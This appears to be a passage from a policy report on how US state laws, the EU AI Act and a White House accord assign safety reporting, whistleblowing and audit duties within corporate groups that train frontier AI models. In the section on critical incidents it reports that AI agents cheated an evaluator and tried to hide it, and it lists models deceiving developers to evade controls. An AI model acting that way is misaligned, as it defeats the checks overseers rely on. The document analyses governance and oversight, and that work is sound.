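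| Rule | Company with the duty | Affiliates | Whom it must inform inside | Whom it must inform outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The one that trained the model | Their revenue counts | Its officers and directors, each quarter, about staff warnings | The state's emergency office, within 15 days of discovering an incident |
| New York RAISE Act | The one that trained the model | Their revenue counts | Nobody specified | An office in the financial regulator, within 72 hours |
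| Illinois SB 315 | The one that trained the model | Their revenue counts | Its officers and directors, each quarter, about staff warnings | The state's emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours, and a yearly auditor from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | The "provider", which markets the model under its own name | Not part of the test | Under the code, a board committee or independent body that oversees the risk | The EU's AI Office, and companies that build products on the model |
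| White House accord | Each company that signed | Not mentioned | An independent committee of the board | An outside auditor or evaluator |

The state laws define an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same owner. Under the Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A lab that earns $20 million therefore counts as large if its parent earns $600 million, but the duties fall on the lab, not the parent.

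Who counts as the developer is open to some argument. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to any "person" that trains a frontier model, and a person can be a "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase that also appears in the Illinois law. A regulator could argue that two sister companies that trained a model together are one developer, but this would be harder to argue about a sister company that only sells the model.

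*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that rules should apply to corporate entities instead of individual models, because models now change almost weekly. Such rules would cover a firm's internal processes and all its models. In a corporate group, lawmakers would still have to decide whether the rules applied to the lab, its parent or both.

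The EU's definition of a provider could place the duty on one company in a group while another has the knowledge. A provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If a sales company commissions a model from its sister lab and sells it under its own brand, the sales company may be the provider, although the lab's staff are the ones who know the test results. The American laws have the opposite weakness, because they bind the lab but may not cover the company that deals with customers.

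New York and Illinois also require large developers to declare who owns them. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. If the parent is publicly traded, New York requires the statement to list only those who own at least half of the developer. The regulator learns something about the companies that own the developer, but the ownership rules do not require the developer to disclose which sister companies sell its models.

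### Warnings from staff

California's law also requires large developers to let safety staff report a catastrophic danger anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month and show its officers and directors the reports and responses at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer does not show it to that person.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar channel in Illinois and notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Employees in California can also sue over retaliation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that only the attorney general can enforce the frontier AI laws in Illinois and New York.

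The Californian channel only has to carry warnings as far as the developer's own board. If Google LLC trained Gemini, the warnings need not reach Alphabet's directors. xAI probably no longer has its own board, so if it is still the legal developer of Grok, the warnings may go only to its officers. OpenAI is better placed, because the chair of its safety committee is entitled to whatever the company's directors regularly receive.

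The protection against retaliation has similar limits. It covers warnings to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a fellow safety employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. A tester who warns a counterpart at a sister company is not clearly protected, though other whistleblower laws may help. The law also protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Devin Kim, who says xAI fired him over his warnings about Grok, worked on training models, so he might not have qualified even if the law had been in force at the time.

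### A dangerous discovery in a model already on sale

Suppose a group owns a lab and a software company. For two months, the software company has been selling a product that includes a model the lab trained. The lab's testers discover that the model can give expert help with making a biological weapon, an ability that earlier tests missed. As far as anyone knows, no customer has tried to get such help.

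Under the three state laws this discovery is not a "critical safety incident", so the deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours never start. The term covers four kinds of event:

- somebody steals or tampers with the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured
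- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Even the Hugging Face breach may not have qualified. Nobody died, and no public information suggests damage near the $1 billion the laws use to define a catastrophe. The fourth kind is the most likely to fit. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it during a test of hacking, not deception. A lawyer could still dispute whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

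The lab in the example must also follow its own published safety framework, so if it has promised to add safeguards after such a finding, it must add them. California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for each violation after the first. The lab also can't keep telling the public that the model doesn't help with weapons. But it has to publish a new safety summary only when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and the summaries it sends to the state every three months cover only the risks of using its models internally.

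If the lab's managers withhold the finding, a tester in California or Illinois can report it through the anonymous channel, and the lab's directors should hear of it within about three months. In Illinois, the auditor may also discover, perhaps a year later, that the lab broke its own framework. By then the software company will have sold much more of the product.

The EU's rules come closest to requiring a warning. If the lab is the provider, it must keep its documentation up to date for companies that build the model into their products, including the software company, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do. A lab that has signed the code must also revise its risk report to the AI Office when it has reason to think its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. But the documentation duty is meant to help other companies build products. It sets no deadline for an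 urgent warning and allows the lab to protect its trade secrets.

Under the White House accord, the lab's internal team would report to the board committee, which has to make sure that somebody fixes the problem. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to "the board of directors" without specifying whether this is the parent's board or the lab's. A committee of the parent's board could tell the software company to stop selling, while a committee of the lab's board could only ask it to. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, and the ambiguity matters for two of these six companies.

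None of these rules plainly requires one company in a group to warn another that a model is more dangerous than previously thought. Nor do they ensure that the software company tells the lab about harm the model causes. If one of the software company's customers uses the model to hurt people, the software company will probably hear first. In the American states, it has no duty to report the incident because it did not train the model, though it may use the channel that the states must provide for the public. The lab's reporting deadline starts only when the lab finds out.

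In New York and Illinois, the reporting period at least starts earlier than under the rule that Toyota exploited by prolonging its investigations. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they learn facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. New York's law has the same test but adds "or" 72 hours from "a determination", so a developer might try to argue that the later date applies.

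The missing warning matters less when the model runs on the lab's own servers, since the lab can add a filter there without asking anyone. It matters much more if the software company runs its own copy or has retrained the model in a way that removed some safeguards. A short clause would fix this by requiring that, within a fixed number of days, a developer tell every company that sells or runs the model about a newly found severe danger, and those companies tell the developer about serious harm, whether or not they have the same owner.

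### How the frameworks scored

The state laws punish developers for breaking their own frameworks, so what the laws require depends largely on what the frameworks promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 20% on governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision.

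They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a developer would get if it copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion. For example, if one developer scores 80% for its risk officer and nothing for its internal audit, and another scores the reverse, each averages 40% but the ceiling is 80%. In the study, the ceiling for governance was 75%, by far the highest of the four areas. Most of what the frameworks lack on governance is therefore something at least one competitor has already promised.

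The developers scored lowest on the reporting lines that mattered at BP. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and it scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati group G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a release.

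These results do not show that belonging to a group makes a framework worse. The highest overall score (Anthropic, 34%) and the lowest (Cohere, 8%) both went to stand-alone companies. Microsoft, the parent of a large group, did better than OpenAI on the risk officer. Twelve developers are too few to separate the effect of ownership from differences in size, age and attitude. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure what companies have written down, which may not match what they do.

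The EU code goes further than most of these frameworks did. Developers that sign it must allocate responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company. They can do this by having a board committee oversee the risks and a senior executive monitor them, provided that executive does not also run research or product development. Andrew Hopkins wanted a similar separation at BP. But the code applies to the company that signs it, so a group could comply at its lab without assigning anyone to watch the lab's sister companies.

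### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis called the direction right but thought the details still needed work.

An evaluator embedded in the lab can notice things that a yearly auditor would miss, such as a strange result in a training run or an argument between engineers about whether to report it. Such an evaluator might have misjudged the early signs of the Hugging Face breach, as OpenAI's staff did, but would have had less reason to hope that the matter was minor.

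Whether an evaluator helps inform the whole group depends on the evaluator's contract. An evaluator who may speak only to the lab's managers can't inform the rest of the group directly. The contract would have to let the evaluator contact the parent's board and any sister company that runs the model. It should probably also give the evaluator access to those sister companies, since the lab may not know how they have changed the model or what their customers do with it.

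Evaluators could also share lessons between rival developers. Ball points out that developers who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, and suggests that a third party could pass it on. That risk gives companies in the same group little excuse for not sharing such information with each other, because American antitrust law generally treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiaries as a single firm.

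### A map of who can stop a release

Embedded evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each developer to publish who can. They would accept an answer only if it names a person, gives the date the arrangement began, includes a number that outsiders can check, and shows that somebody has used or tested the power to stop. They would also accept an honest "we have not yet stopped anything". A map for the invented group might look like this.

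| Decision | Who can stop it | Since | Decisions changed after a challenge | Power last tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab gives a model to another company | The lab's head of testing, by name | January 2026 | 2 of 9 | March 2026 |
| Lab keeps its own AI agents running | The duty manager, by name | June 2026 | 5 of 40 | Never |
| Software company goes on selling the model | Nobody | – | – | – |

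The last row is the most useful because it shows directors a gap before anything has gone wrong. Real developers would also find some cells hard to fill in. Google's framework gives the decision to an unnamed "governance function", which would fail the test. OpenAI could enter the two delays its committee has requested, but it has not published their dates.

Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer counting changed decisions to counting blocked ones, because a good challenge often improves a plan before anyone has to block it. They warn that if staff record an objection only after the decision, the map will make it look as if dissent mattered when it could not have changed anything. Because naming one person may also place too little responsibility on everyone else, they want the record to include who supplied the evidence and who challenged it, but they would keep the challengers' names from the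 public.

### Cost, secrecy and capture

Developers can object that this checking is expensive. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but a California Assembly analysis records that legislators later dropped them to address opponents' concerns. The $500 million threshold spares small independent companies, and a small lab in a rich group can ask its parent to pay. Delay is likely to be a bigger problem than expense if a launch has to wait for an evaluator. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest starting by publishing a map because that delays nothing, although they admit that the first company to do so may be somewhat embarrassed.

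Secrecy is a stronger objection to evaluators than to maps. A person with an employee's access could leak a method worth billions of dollars, or a recipe for a weapon. The Illinois law lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises and restrict what the auditors copy or write down. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention that the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites from 1987. The comparison is limited, because an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, while an evaluator may need to see exactly how a model works. A map shows who makes decisions but not what the model can do, though hackers and impatient investors can use it to find out whom to pressure.

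Capture, in which evaluators come to share the outlook of the company they check, is the hardest problem to solve. An evaluator who works alongside the engineers for years may start to see a delay as they do. The accord lets companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method. Illinois forbids developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The rule also doesn't mention affiliates, so it is unclear whether an auditor that earns most of its income from the developer's parent company would count as independent.

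One answer is to involve the government in choosing auditors. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that requires a study of the idea. Licensing would exclude the worst auditors, but developers could still look for the most lenient licensed one. A regulator could choose the evaluators itself, as prosecutors chose Toyota's monitor, and move them to another developer every few years, though each new evaluator would need months to learn whom to ask.
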